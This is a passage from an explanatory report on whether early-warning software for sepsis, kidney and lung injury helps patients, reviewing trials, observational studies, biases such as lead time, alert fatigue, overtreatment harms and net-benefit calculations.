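An early, correct alert helps a patient only if staff do not already suspect the illness, an effective treatment exists at that stage, staff give it, and it works better early than late. Even a model with a high AUROC will not help the patient unless all four conditions are met.

As earlier sections described, staff often recognise kidney and lung injury late, while a sepsis alert typically comes only a few hours before they act, and may come after. Whether an earlier warning helps patients also depends on the available treatments and whether staff use them.

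### What an hour of delay costs in sepsis

Antibiotics are the main sepsis treatment that an alert could speed up. Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour of delay came with a 4% increase in mortality. In septic shock, Kumar and colleagues (2006) found that survival fell by an average of 7.6% for each hour that patients with low blood pressure went without effective antibiotics. In *The timing of early antibiotics and hospital mortality in sepsis* (2017), a study of 35,000 emergency patients in northern California, an hour's delay came with a rise in mortality of 0.3 percentage points in sepsis without organ failure, 0.4 points in severe sepsis and 1.8 points in septic shock.

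These studies compared patients whom doctors happened to treat sooner or later. Doctors treat the sickest patients fastest, and those patients die more often anyway, which makes delay look less harmful than it is. But patients who have vague symptoms or arrive on a crowded night wait longer and may do worse for reasons unrelated to antibiotics, which can make delay look more harmful than it is. Researchers can adjust for recorded severity but not for everything a doctor sees. The studies also include only patients who turned out to have sepsis, so they leave out anyone who received antibiotics without needing them.

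A randomised trial avoids this confounding, and the largest one on very early antibiotics took place in Dutch ambulances. *Prehospital antibiotics in the ambulance for sepsis* (Alam, Oskam and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of this trial, PHANTASi, which covered ten ambulance services and 34 hospitals. According to The Hospitalist, the trial had 1,535 patients with suspected sepsis in the ambulance-antibiotics group and 1,137 in the usual-care group. The ambulance group typically got antibiotics 26 minutes before arriving at hospital and the usual-care group 70 minutes after, a difference of about an hour and a half. After 28 days, 8% of each group had died.

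The trial can't show whether giving antibiotics an hour earlier saves lives. If each hour of delay raises mortality by a relative 4%, giving antibiotics an hour and a half earlier should lower it from 8% to about 7.5%. The trial's confidence interval ran from 26% fewer deaths to 24% more, so it includes that effect. Reliably detecting such a small difference would take roughly 45,000 patients in each group.

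The patients were also less ill than those for whom speed probably matters most. Only 4% were in septic shock, and almost a quarter were already taking oral antibiotics, according to IAMED, a medical education blog. Usual care was also fast. Before the trial, patients waited a median of 93 minutes after arrival for antibiotics, and the wait fell to 70 minutes in the usual-care group once ambulance crews had learned to recognise sepsis. Prabath Nanayakkara, one of the investigators, cautioned that countries with slower ambulances might see different results. *Prehospital antibiotics and intravenous fluids for patients with sepsis* (Scales, Rogowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for another randomised trial, which tests early antibiotics and early fluids separately and together.

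The 2026 guidelines from the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) set the urgency by how likely sepsis is.

| Patient's condition | Advice on antibiotics |
|---|---|
| Possible, probable or definite septic shock | Immediately, ideally within an hour of recognition |
| Probable or definite sepsis without shock | Immediately, ideally within an hour of recognition |
| Possible sepsis without shock | Investigate quickly, and treat within three hours of first suspicion if concern about infection persists |
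| Infection unlikely, no shock | Hold off and keep watching closely |

The panel rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every row. It also suggests giving antibiotics in the ambulance to patients with probable sepsis and low blood pressure if a hospital assessment is more than an hour away. The guidelines' lead author, Hallie Prescott, is more emphatic about speed in CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship*, where she says that "the faster you can diagnose sepsis and initiate treatment, the better patients do".

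A patient who gets an alert six hours before onset usually belongs in one of the bottom two rows, where the recommended response is to examine the patient, take cultures, measure lactate and watch more closely. The estimates of harm per hour come from patients who already had sepsis, so they don't show the benefit of taking these steps six hours earlier.

Even for patients who need antibiotics, the benefit per alert is small. In the invented example from the first section, 1,000 patients produce 115 alerts, and 18 of the 30 patients who develop sepsis get one. Suppose staff did not yet suspect sepsis in nine of the 18, acted on the alert in six of those, and gave antibiotics two hours sooner. If 10% of septic patients die and each hour of delay raises that risk by a relative 4%, each of the six becomes about 0.8 percentage points more likely to survive. The alerts would then save about one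 life per 21,000 patients, or per 2,400 alerts. If all six were in septic shock, and each hour of delay added 1.8 percentage points to their risk of death, the alerts would save about one life per 530 alerts.

### Preventing kidney injury after surgery

No drug reliably prevents or reverses acute kidney injury. Doctors can correct low blood pressure and fluid imbalance, stop drugs that harm the kidneys, and avoid high blood sugar. KDIGO recommends a care bundle of such measures for patients at high risk.

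The best evidence for the bundle comes from trials that used a urine test instead of software to choose patients. The test measures two proteins, TIMP-2 and IGFBP7, that kidney cells release under stress, and it can be positive hours before creatinine rises. PrevAKI, a 2017 trial at one German hospital, tested the bundle in 276 patients who had a positive result after heart surgery. Kidney injury developed within 72 hours in 55.1% of patients who received the bundle and 71.7% of those who received standard care. The two groups did not differ in deaths or dialysis.

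A 2021 trial repeated the test in 278 patients at several hospitals, mainly to see whether staff could deliver the bundle. Staff gave the full bundle to 65.4% of patients in the treatment group and 4.2% in the standard-care group. Kidney injury of any severity was no less common in the treatment group (46.3% against 41.5%), but moderate or severe injury was less common (14.0% against 23.9%).

BigpAK-2, published in 2025, is the largest of these trials, with 1,180 patients who tested positive after major surgery at 34 European hospitals. Within 72 hours, 14.4% of the bundle group and 22.3% of the standard-care group developed moderate or severe kidney injury, so staff had to treat about 13 patients to prevent one case. The test's PPV for moderate or severe injury under standard care was thus about 22%. Most of the treated patients would not have developed moderate or severe injury even without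 the bundle, but careful fluid management and pausing drugs that can harm the kidneys carry less risk than an unnecessary course of antibiotics.

Staff knew which patients were receiving the bundle, and the outcome depends partly on creatinine. Extra fluid dilutes creatinine, as the earlier calculation showed, so some of the injuries that the bundle seemed to prevent could have occurred without showing up in the blood test. The trials show that the bundle helps patients with positive tests, but they enrolled no one else, so they can't show that choosing patients by the test works better than treating everyone after major surgery.

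These results don't transfer easily to a model that runs all day on a hospital ward. Surgery stresses the kidneys at a known time, and the researchers tested urine within hours of it. A software alert may come long after the damage, or before the event that will cause it. The next section covers a trial in which pop-up alerts about existing kidney injury did not improve patients' outcomes.

### Preventing lung injury

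Researchers have had less success with lung injury. In LIPS-A (2016), 16 US hospitals used a risk score similar to the emergency-department score described earlier to identify at-risk emergency patients, then gave them aspirin or a placebo for up to a week. ARDS developed within seven days in 10.3% of the aspirin group (20 patients) and 8.7% of the placebo group (17 patients). With so few cases, the result is compatible with anything from a one-third reduction in the odds of ARDS to more than a doubling. Doctors could identify at-risk patients on arrival but still had no drug that clearly helped them.

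The best-supported way to protect the lungs of patients on a ventilator is to limit the tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath relative to the patient's ideal body weight, because large breaths can overstretch lung tissue. For patients with sepsis and ARDS, SCCM recommends 6 mL/kg rather than more than 10 mL/kg, and rates the certainty of the evidence as high.

The evidence for using low tidal volumes before ARDS develops is weaker. In a 2010 trial of 150 ventilated patients without lung injury, 2 of the 76 patients on 6 mL/kg developed it, compared with 10 of the 74 on 10 mL/kg. The researchers stopped the trial early, which tends to inflate the estimated benefit. PReVENT (2018), a Dutch trial of 961 patients, compared a strategy of 4 to 6 mL/kg with one that allowed up to 10 mL/kg. ARDS developed in 3.8% and 5.0% of patients, respectively, and both groups had a median of 21 days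 alive and off the ventilator in the first 28.

For patients with respiratory failure from sepsis but no ARDS, SCCM suggests tidal volumes of 6 to 8 mL/kg, with low certainty. A hospital that follows this advice already ventilates these patients fairly gently, so predicting ARDS a day ahead would change little. A prompt alert at onset could matter more. Staff often miss ARDS or diagnose it late, which is why SCCM advises regular checks, and the evidence for treating established ARDS is much stronger.

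### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

The largest randomised trial of sepsis alerts, SCREEN, tested a simple rule with no machine learning. Five hospitals in Saudi Arabia used quick SOFA, a bedside score that counts fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered alertness. A ward patient with at least two of these signs within 12 hours triggered an alert. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which all wards started with silent alerts and small groups switched to visible ones in random order, every two or three months.

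An appraisal by Critical Care Reviews reports that, among 60,055 patients, 3.2% of those with visible alerts and 3.1% of those with silent alerts died in hospital by day 90. After the researchers adjusted for calendar time and differences between wards, the relative risk of death with visible alerts was 0.85, a 15% reduction (confidence interval 7% to 23%).

The adjustment matters so much because the wards with visible alerts were mostly observed later, when COVID-19 was more common. At admission, 11.8% of their patients had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% in the silent periods. Adjusting for time is correct for this design, but the whole estimated benefit depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

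The recorded changes in care also do not easily explain the size of the adjusted effect. The trial's estimate of one life saved per 206 patients screened implies about 143 lives saved among the 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts, of whom only 4,299 triggered an alert. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reported that staff were more likely to test lactate and order fluids after a visible alert. Within 12 hours, 14.4% of patients with a visible alert had fluids, compared with 6.8% in the silent periods, a difference of about 330 patients. Fluids alone would explain the result only if they saved a life for every two or three extra patients treated. Closer attention from nurses and an imperfect adjustment for time could each account for some of the rest.

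SCREEN tested detection, since quick SOFA measures signs that are already abnormal. The first visible alert came a median of 23 hours after the patient reached the ward. The wards with visible alerts also had more *Clostridioides difficile* infections, which antibiotics can cause, and more patients starting dialysis.

Three smaller randomised studies used risk models. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2024) found only one eligible trial of an AI alert, which tested the InSight system in intensive care. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes two others, both in emergency departments. One combined the first Epic model with an automatic message to a pharmacist, and the other tested a machine-learning alert in a Thai hospital.

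| Alert | Patients with results | Change in care | Outcome for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| InSight | 142 | Not given in the guideline | Deaths 9.0% with alerts, 21.3% without |
| Epic v1 with pharmacist message | 598 | Median time to antibiotics 2.3 hours, against 3.0 | Median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital in the first 28, against 22.5 |
| Thai emergency alert | 574 | Antibiotics within one hour in 68.4%, against 60.1% | Deaths not given in the review |

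The reduction in deaths with InSight is too large to accept without more evidence. The difference of 12 percentage points comes from a trial of 142 people, with 6 deaths in the InSight group and 16 in the control group. Dascena, the company that sold the system, employed some of the researchers.

The Epic trial is more believable because the extra speed is modest and the pharmacist message gave someone a specific task. But the researchers tested the score and the message together, so much of the effect may have come from the pharmacist. In Thailand, the alert cut the median time from 50 to 46 minutes in a department that was already fast. Both emergency alerts were used for patients who had just arrived ill, so the studies mainly tested whether software can speed up recognition.

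### TREWS, COMPOSER and other systems in live use

Other hospitals have introduced an alert and compared deaths without randomising patients. The best-known example is the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied the 6,877 patients with sepsis who had an alert before their first antibiotics. When clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment than when they did not, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

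The study compared patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed with patients whose alerts they dismissed, ignored or reached late. Clinicians confirm alerts more readily when sepsis is obvious and the ward is quiet, and both conditions may also improve patients' outcomes. In a companion analysis, when clinicians confirmed alerts promptly, they ordered antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner. If each hour of earlier treatment lowers mortality by 4%, the usual estimate, that would lower mortality by about 7%, well short of the 18.7% reduction. Either early treatment matters more than that estimate suggests, or the two groups differed in ways the adjustment missed.

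Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, evaluated COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments. COMPOSER is a neural network that estimates the risk of sepsis within the next four hours. It is closer to true prediction than SCREEN's rule, although everyone in the study developed sepsis within 12 hours of arrival and the paper does not report how long before onset the alerts came. An alert appeared when a nurse opened the patient's chart, unless staff had already started sepsis treatment. Nurses could answer that they did not suspect an infection, that treatment was under way, or that they would tell a doctor immediately. They chose the last option for about 55% of alerts.

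The study compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the alert's launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. A statistical model projected what mortality would have been without the alert.

| | Before launch | Projected after launch, no alert | Actual after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-hospital deaths | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full sepsis care bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
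| Antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Fluids on time in shock or low blood pressure | 54.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |

The main result is that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than projected without the alert (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 fewer deaths. More than half of that difference comes from a projected rise in mortality from 10.3% to 11.4%, and the rest from the observed fall. The projection allows for season, comorbidity and other factors, and a rise is plausible because the alert was launched in December, when sepsis deaths tend to be higher. But the study had no hospital without the alert to check the projection against. Mortality fell significantly at one of the two hospitals and did not change significantly at the other.

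The number of alerts also casts doubt on the estimate of 22 lives saved. Staff saw about 235 alerts a month, or roughly 1,100 over the study. Earlier tests of the model gave a PPV of 20%, which would mean only about 225 of the alerts were for patients with sepsis. Saving 22 of those patients would have cut their mortality by almost ten percentage points, but the projected mortality for all septic patients was 11.4%. The effect is possible only if the live PPV was much higher than 20%, if the patients with alerts were unusually ill, or if the project improved care for patients who never triggered an alert. Boussina and colleagues suggest the last explanation, since the launch may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general. They had also spent the six months before the launch surveying and training nurses.

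Patients also got antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to tell a doctor. In the study's example, an 80-year-old man would then wait 7.7 hours from triage, compared with 14.5 hours if the nurse had answered that no infection was suspected. But nurses promise to tell a doctor when they see signs of infection, and a doctor would probably treat those patients sooner even without the alert. Patients whose treatment was already under way had almost the same advantage.

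In two other large studies, mortality also fell, but its link to the alert was weak. One of them, *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026), followed the staggered launch in Korean hospitals of software that predicts cardiac arrest on general wards. Among 8,336 admissions with sepsis, mortality fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, a 22% fall after adjustment. Patients with alerts moved to stronger antibiotics 2.6 hours sooner, a difference well within the range of chance.

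*Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) used records of 718,000 patients in English hospital groups between 2010 and 2020. In the three groups that introduced a sepsis screening tool, the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower afterwards. The fall remained significant in two of the three after the researchers allowed for the existing downward trend.

Sepsis care has improved for many years for reasons unrelated to alerts, which is a problem for the pooled figures too. Comparing a hospital before and after a launch overstates the software's benefit unless the analysis corrects for that trend. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 22 studies with a total of 19,580 patients, and only one of the studies was randomised. Its pooled risk of death was 19% lower with alerts, according to Kshatri (2026) in *From AUC to Action*.

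### Lead-time bias

Alerts can also appear to save lives because they change when the clock starts. Suppose a patient meets the definition of sepsis at hour 40 and dies at hour 100, having survived for 60 hours after diagnosis. An alert at hour 28 makes the same patient's survival 72 hours if researchers count from the alert, although the death happens at the same moment. With T as onset, a as the first alert and D as death,

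D − a = (D − T) + (T − a).

The measured survival grows by exactly the achieved lead time, T − a, even when treatment does nothing.

Lead-time bias is large for average survival time but small for 28-day mortality. An alert 12 hours earlier ends the 28 days 12 hours sooner, so it excludes only the deaths in those last 12 hours. The number of deaths before discharge doesn't depend on when the count starts, so lead-time bias doesn't affect the mortality results for TREWS and COMPOSER.

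In the COMPOSER study, patients' SOFA scores changed by an average of 3.56 points in the 72 hours after onset, compared with a projected 3.71. Onset was defined as the first order for cultures or antibiotics. If an alert prompted a doctor to place that order three hours sooner, the 72 hours would also start three hours sooner and cover a different part of the illness.

Early orders can also change who counts as a patient with sepsis. The two departments recorded 7.2 sepsis cases a day before COMPOSER's launch and 7.9 afterwards, about 11% more. If the extra cases were mild infections that staff would not previously have cultured and treated, the death rate would fall even if no additional patients survived because of the warnings. A projected rate of 11.4% would fall to about 10.3% if none of the extra patients died. Winter infections could explain the increase equally well. The typical organ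 score and lactate level at onset did not change, which suggests there was no large increase in mild cases.

A similar distortion, length bias, arises because an alert has more chances to catch patients who worsen slowly, and these patients tend to do better anyway. Comparing patients who had an early alert with those who didn't would therefore make the software look more effective than it is. In the earlier study of septic shock, the lowest-risk patients took about three times as long to reach shock after the alert as the highest-risk patients.

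Researchers can avoid all three distortions if they measure outcomes from an event whose timing the alert can't change and include every patient from that point on. SCREEN did this by counting deaths within 90 days of ward admission among all patients on its wards, including the large majority who never triggered an alert.

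## How early and unreliable alerts can harm patients

An alert affects a patient only through what staff do in response. A false alert can take staff time from patients who need it more, prompt a treatment with side effects, point staff towards the wrong diagnosis, or make them slower to answer the next alert. The absence of an alert can also cause harm if staff take it as a sign that the patient is safe. Researchers have measured some of these harms, such as unneeded antibiotics, much better than others.

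### Time, attention and alert fatigue

If a nurse needed ten minutes to check each patient whom the second Epic model flagged, staff at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied would spend 3.5 to 6 hours on checks for each case of sepsis that began in the next 12 hours. Alerts were most frequent just after patients arrived, so much of this work would fall on staff already busy with new patients. None of the sepsis studies described earlier measured whether other patients waited longer as a result.

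Alert fatigue is the tendency to disregard alerts, including important ones, because there are so many. It is an understandable response to low PPV. If 4% of alerts are right, as Tuttle and colleagues found when they counted individual predictions, a nurse who checks 20 alerts has a 44% chance of finding that all of them were wrong. With a PPV of 60%, the chance that five alerts in a row are wrong is 1%. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a PPV of 60% is a reasonable balance between fatigue and better decisions. That is more than twice the highest PPV that Wong and colleagues measured for v2.

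There is little direct evidence on how quickly staff responses fall as alerts become more frequent or less accurate. None of the trials described here varied the number or accuracy of alerts and measured how often staff acted. Nurses in San Diego said they would tell a doctor after about 55% of COMPOSER's alerts, but they saw only about eight a day. This shows that staff can stay responsive when alerts are few, but not how they respond when there are many. Kamran and colleagues note that alerts about patients whom staff are already treating may also cause fatigue, though most studies count these alerts as correct.

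### Why an early alert is hard to act on

The earlier an alert comes, the more likely the patient is to still look well. Suppose an alert at 08:00 correctly warns of sepsis that will begin at 20:00. The nurse finds a normal temperature, pulse and blood pressure, and the patient feels fine. A lactate test is normal, and there is no obvious site of infection to sample. The nurse goes home at 19:00 and may never learn that the alert was right.

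Correct early alerts can therefore seem false to the staff who answer them. If only six of the 18 correctly flagged patients in the invented example have visible signs when checked, staff find signs after about 5% of alerts, although the PPV is 16%. A clinician who has checked many patients and found nothing will probably discount the next alert, and a longer lead time makes this worse even if the PPV stays the same.

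Vital signs don't reliably show whether a patient has a bacterial infection either. Bae, Smith and Monogue (2022), in *A case–control study evaluating the unnecessary use of intravenous broad-spectrum antibiotics*, reviewed 218 patients at a Dallas emergency department who had at least two signs of inflammation and received these antibiotics. Abnormal temperature, heart rate and breathing rate were about as common in patients without a bacterial infection as in those with one. A clinician who gets an early alert must therefore either wait, which uses up the lead time, or treat on weak evidence.

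### Antibiotics for patients without an infection

In the same Dallas study, the department's protocol was to start intravenous antibiotics within an hour if a patient had two signs of inflammation or a doctor suspected sepsis. Of the 218 patients, 79 (36%) had no confirmed or suspected bacterial infection, and 45% of those 79 went home with more antibiotics.

Within 90 days, seven of the 218 had a *Clostridioides difficile* infection and six had an infection with drug-resistant bacteria. The study had no untreated comparison group, so it can't show that the antibiotics caused these infections. Staff used the hospital's sepsis order set for only 29% of the patients, so doctors may have prescribed many of the antibiotics for other reasons. The 36% is best read as the rate of overtreatment before a hospital adds a predictive alert.

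Estimates of the harm from an unneeded course of antibiotics differ about tenfold. In a 2017 study by Tamma and colleagues, summarised in The Hospitalist, 287 courses (19%) were not clinically indicated, and 56 of those (20%) caused an adverse event. No patients died from antibiotic side effects. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, 24% of all the adverse events in that study prolonged a hospital stay, 3% led to a new admission and 61% led to extra tests.

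The lower estimate comes from *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* (Gupta, Flanders and colleagues, 2024). Among 2,079 patients whom doctors treated for pneumonia without good evidence of it, 2.1% of those who took antibiotics for more than three days had an adverse event, compared with 0.4% of those who stopped sooner. The group that stopped sooner had only one event, so the ratio between the groups is very uncertain. Deaths within 30 days of discharge were similar, at 3.3% and 3.1%. Gupta and colleagues counted only adverse events that a doctor had documented, which probably explains much of the gap between the two studies.

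These rates allow a rough comparison with the benefit of alerts. By the earlier calculation, 2,400 alerts would save one life, and about 2,000 of them would be false. If staff gave antibiotics after one in ten false alerts, 200 patients would receive them unnecessarily. At Tamma's rate, about 40 of these patients would have an adverse event, and about ten would stay in hospital longer. At Gupta and colleagues' rate, about four would have an adverse event.

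The calculation leaves out drug resistance, which also harms patients who never had an alert. The extra *C. difficile* infections in the SCREEN trial are some evidence of this wider harm.

A correct alert can also lead to the wrong antibiotic. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence of Antibiotic-Resistant Pathogens in Culture-Proven Sepsis*, studied 17,430 patients with proven infections at 104 US hospitals. Two-thirds received drugs aimed at resistant bacteria, but only about a quarter had such bacteria. Patients whose drugs were needlessly broad or did not work against their bacteria were more likely to die, even after adjustment for how ill they were. Doctors tend to give broader drugs to patients who worry them, so the adjustment may not have fully captured how ill those patients were.

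### Settling on the wrong diagnosis

An alert that names sepsis can lead staff to anchor on that diagnosis and stop looking for other explanations. A study of 17,290 patients treated for pneumonia in 48 Michigan hospitals shows how persistent a wrong diagnosis can be, although it did not involve software alerts. Of these patients, 12% had fewer than two signs or symptoms of pneumonia or no supporting chest scan. Guidelines advise doctors to stop antibiotics within two to three days if they find no evidence of infection, but 88% of this group took them for longer.

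Patients with dementia had 1.8 times the odds of a wrong diagnosis, and patients who arrived confused for other reasons had similar odds. Confusion adds points to SOFA and quick SOFA, so a sepsis alert could make doctors more likely to diagnose infection in the same patients. Gupta and colleagues warn that a wrong diagnosis can delay treatment for the real illness, such as heart failure or lung cancer, but they did not measure the delay.

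### False reassurance

The absence of an alert may also reassure staff more than it should. In the invented example, 885 of the 1,000 patients have no alert, and 12 of those 885 develop sepsis. The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who stay free of the condition, is 98.6%. But 97% of all the patients stay free of sepsis, so the absence of an alert lowers a patient's estimated risk only from 3% to 1.4%.

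Some patients have no usable score. At the University of Michigan, a rule against using early v2 scores without a blood count excluded 30% of sepsis cases. A threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases therefore caught only 42% of all cases. Staff may have recognised many of the earliest cases without software, because those patients were already ill on arrival.

Muting alerts can also hide cases. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting the system for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones.

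These figures measure how often the absence of an alert is misleading, whether or not it misleads staff. In the earlier Michigan test of v1, staff gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed, which means many clinicians were not relying on it.

### The Yale trial of kidney-injury alerts

The strongest evidence that alerts can harm patients comes from *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). The trial randomised 6,030 adults at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System, four of them teaching hospitals. When a clinician opened the chart of a patient whose creatinine met the KDIGO definition of acute kidney injury, the software assigned the patient to either a pop-up alert or one that it recorded but did not show.

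The pop-up offered to add kidney injury to the patient's problem list and linked to a set of tests. It reappeared each time a clinician opened the chart until they agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, then stopped for 48 hours for that clinician. A median of seven clinicians per patient received alerts.

The alerts came a median of half an hour after the patient's record met the definition of kidney injury, so the trial tested alerts about existing injury rather than prediction. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out never to have had kidney injury, so any harm came from accurate alerts.

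| | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| **All six hospitals** | | |
| Worsening injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Death within 14 days | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Intravenous fluid drip ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Kidney injury on the problem list | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| **Four teaching hospitals** | | |
| Death within 14 days | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| **Two non-teaching hospitals** | | |
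| Worsening injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 24.3% | 16.3% |
| Death within 14 days | 15.6% | 8.6% |

The alerts changed care slightly but did not improve outcomes overall. In the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, the risk of death was 1.82 times as high with alerts as without them (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72), or 1.58 times as high after adjustment for differences between the patients.

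Wilson and colleagues suspected that the extra deaths came from too much fluid overloading patients' hearts and lungs, because doctors ordered more fluid even though the linked order set left it out. But accounting for fluids did not change the result. If fluid orders rose as much in the non-teaching hospitals as across the trial, about 14 extra patients there received a drip, while the alert group had about 27 more deaths than expected. Drugs, specialist consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths either.

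The researchers could not test their possible explanations. The alerts may have distracted staff from more important care, or led them to act unnecessarily for fear of legal trouble. Larger teaching hospitals may also have better safeguards against errors such as wrong drug doses. "We don't have one clear culprit to explain the bad outcomes," Wilson told Medical Xpress (*Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks*, 2021).

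The extra deaths in the non-teaching hospitals could still be due to chance. The researchers divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data, and the extra deaths roughly equal the deaths that the alerts seemed to prevent in the teaching hospitals. If the harm was real, the alerts may also have helped in the teaching hospitals, although that difference was within the range of chance.

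There are also reasons to take the harm seriously. Wilson and colleagues had planned the comparison between hospitals before alerts began at the two sites, and the death rate at those sites in the previous two years matched the usual-care group's 8.6%. But they say that the finding needs further testing and that it is too early to blame non-teaching status.

Later research is inconclusive. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with a total of 41,837 patients. With alerts, deaths were no lower and kidney injury progressed less often, but more patients had dialysis.

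More specific alerts may be safer. The Yale pop-up gave no advice tailored to the patient, and nurses and pharmacists did not see it. Wilson's team then ran a trial with more than 5,000 patients in which the alerts named drugs that could worsen the injury. In *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, Zoler (2022) reports that doctors stopped these drugs more often, that outcomes improved in one subgroup, and that the alerts did not endanger patients.

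### When prevention looks like a false alarm

A successful early alert can be counted as a false alarm. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that warns of low blood pressure in the next six hours. Doctors give fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure stays normal, and the record shows an alert with no event after it.

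Suppose that treatment prevents sepsis in six of the 18 patients with correct alerts in the invented example.

| | Without treatment | After treatment prevents six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by sepsis | 18 of 115 | 12 of 115 |
| PPV | 16% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 18 of 30, or 60% | 12 of 24, or 50% |

The model is as good as before, but both measures have fallen. The true PPV is the measured PPV plus the ratio of prevented cases to alerts, here 10.4% + 6/115 = 15.7%. But nobody can observe how many cases the treatment prevented.

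The kidney trials described earlier show how large this effect could be. Based on the BigpAK-2 results, a hospital that gave the care bundle to every patient with a positive urine test would measure a PPV of about 14% for moderate or severe kidney injury, instead of 22%.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the problem with a model whose true accuracy stayed constant. When the model's alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured PPV was about 65% below its true value and the measured sensitivity was about 40% below. They warn that a hospital could abandon a good model because of results like these.

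Retraining a model on records collected after its alerts began can make it worse. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain pattern of vital signs would develop shock without early treatment, and the hospital sends an alert when the predicted risk is above 30%. Staff treat these patients and prevent half of the cases, so only 20% of them develop shock in the new records. A model retrained on those records predicts a 20% risk and sends no alert. Staff no longer give these patients early treatment, and 40% develop shock again.

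Including treatment as an input does not reliably solve this. Doctors treat the sickest patients, so an ordinary model tends to associate treatment with higher risk. Hospitals could hide alerts for a random group of patients and measure accuracy in that group, but this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the system. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how much the treatment lowers risk and correct the figures accordingly. Their method depends on a good estimate of that effect and works only for models that make one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit a score that updates every 15 minutes.

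Prevented cases probably explain little of the low PPV of current sepsis alerts. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis was as common after hospitals switched to v2 as before. All four sites had used v1 alerts earlier, so the comparison would miss any cases that both versions helped to prevent. Alerts can also raise the measured PPV by prompting the orders that are used to define sepsis.

### The case for accepting false alerts

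Defenders of sensitive alerts argue that a check takes minutes while a missed case can be fatal. At ten minutes each, checking the 2,400 alerts for each life saved would take one full-time nurse 400 hours, or about ten weeks. Many hospitals would accept that if the checks did not delay care for other patients.

Many false alerts occur in patients who are nonetheless ill. *Trends in Empiric Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Use for Suspected Community-Onset Sepsis* notes that many patients with suspected sepsis turn out to have a viral or non-infectious illness. About half of the false alerts from DeepMind's kidney model came during hospital stays in which the patient had kidney injury at another time. Checking these patients can help them if the clinician looks for any cause of deterioration, not only the condition named in the alert.

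The argument is much stronger for checks than for treatment. If staff gave antibiotics after half of all false alerts instead of a tenth, about 1,000 patients would receive them unnecessarily for each life saved, and at Tamma's rate about 200 of them would have an adverse event.

Doctors can limit that harm by stopping antibiotics once infection looks unlikely. In *Early discontinuation of antibiotic therapy initiated in the emergency department*, doctors stopped the drugs early in 51 of 213 older patients. Fewer than 10% of the 51 had to restart them, and deaths did not increase, although the study was too small to show that stopping early was as safe as continuing.

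## Choosing how early to warn

A hospital that installs an early-warning system has to decide how far ahead the system should predict and how many false alerts to accept. Both decisions depend on what staff will do in response to an alert. A false alert that takes five minutes of a pharmacist's time matters much less than one that leads to a course of antibiotics.

### Net benefit

Net benefit puts correct and false alerts on one scale:

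net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of correct alerts (true positives), FP is the number of false ones, and n is the number of patients. The threshold probability, p, is the lowest risk at which staff would want to act. If 5% is the lowest risk of sepsis at which a doctor would check a patient, p is 5%. That doctor accepts 19 unnecessary checks for each case found, so a false alert counts for one-nineteenth of a correct one. The choice of p depends on a judgement about the response and its downsides, not on the model.

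The invented example from the first section has 18 correct alerts and 97 false ones among 1,000 patients. With p at 5%, the net benefit is 18 − 97/19, or 12.9 per 1,000 patients, which is equivalent to finding 12.9 cases with no false alerts. Net benefit is positive whenever the PPV is higher than p. These alerts have a PPV of 16%, so they would do more harm than good if they prompted an action that staff would want to take only when the risk is at least 20%.

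Dutta and colleagues report results for the second Epic model at two alert thresholds. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases with a PPV of 11%, and at a higher threshold it caught 60% with a PPV of 20%. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 visits, calculated from those figures.

| Threshold probability, p | Alert threshold of 9 | Higher alert threshold | Check every patient |
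|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20.4 | 16.2 | 9.6 |
| 5% | 14.4 | 13.9 | −21.7 |
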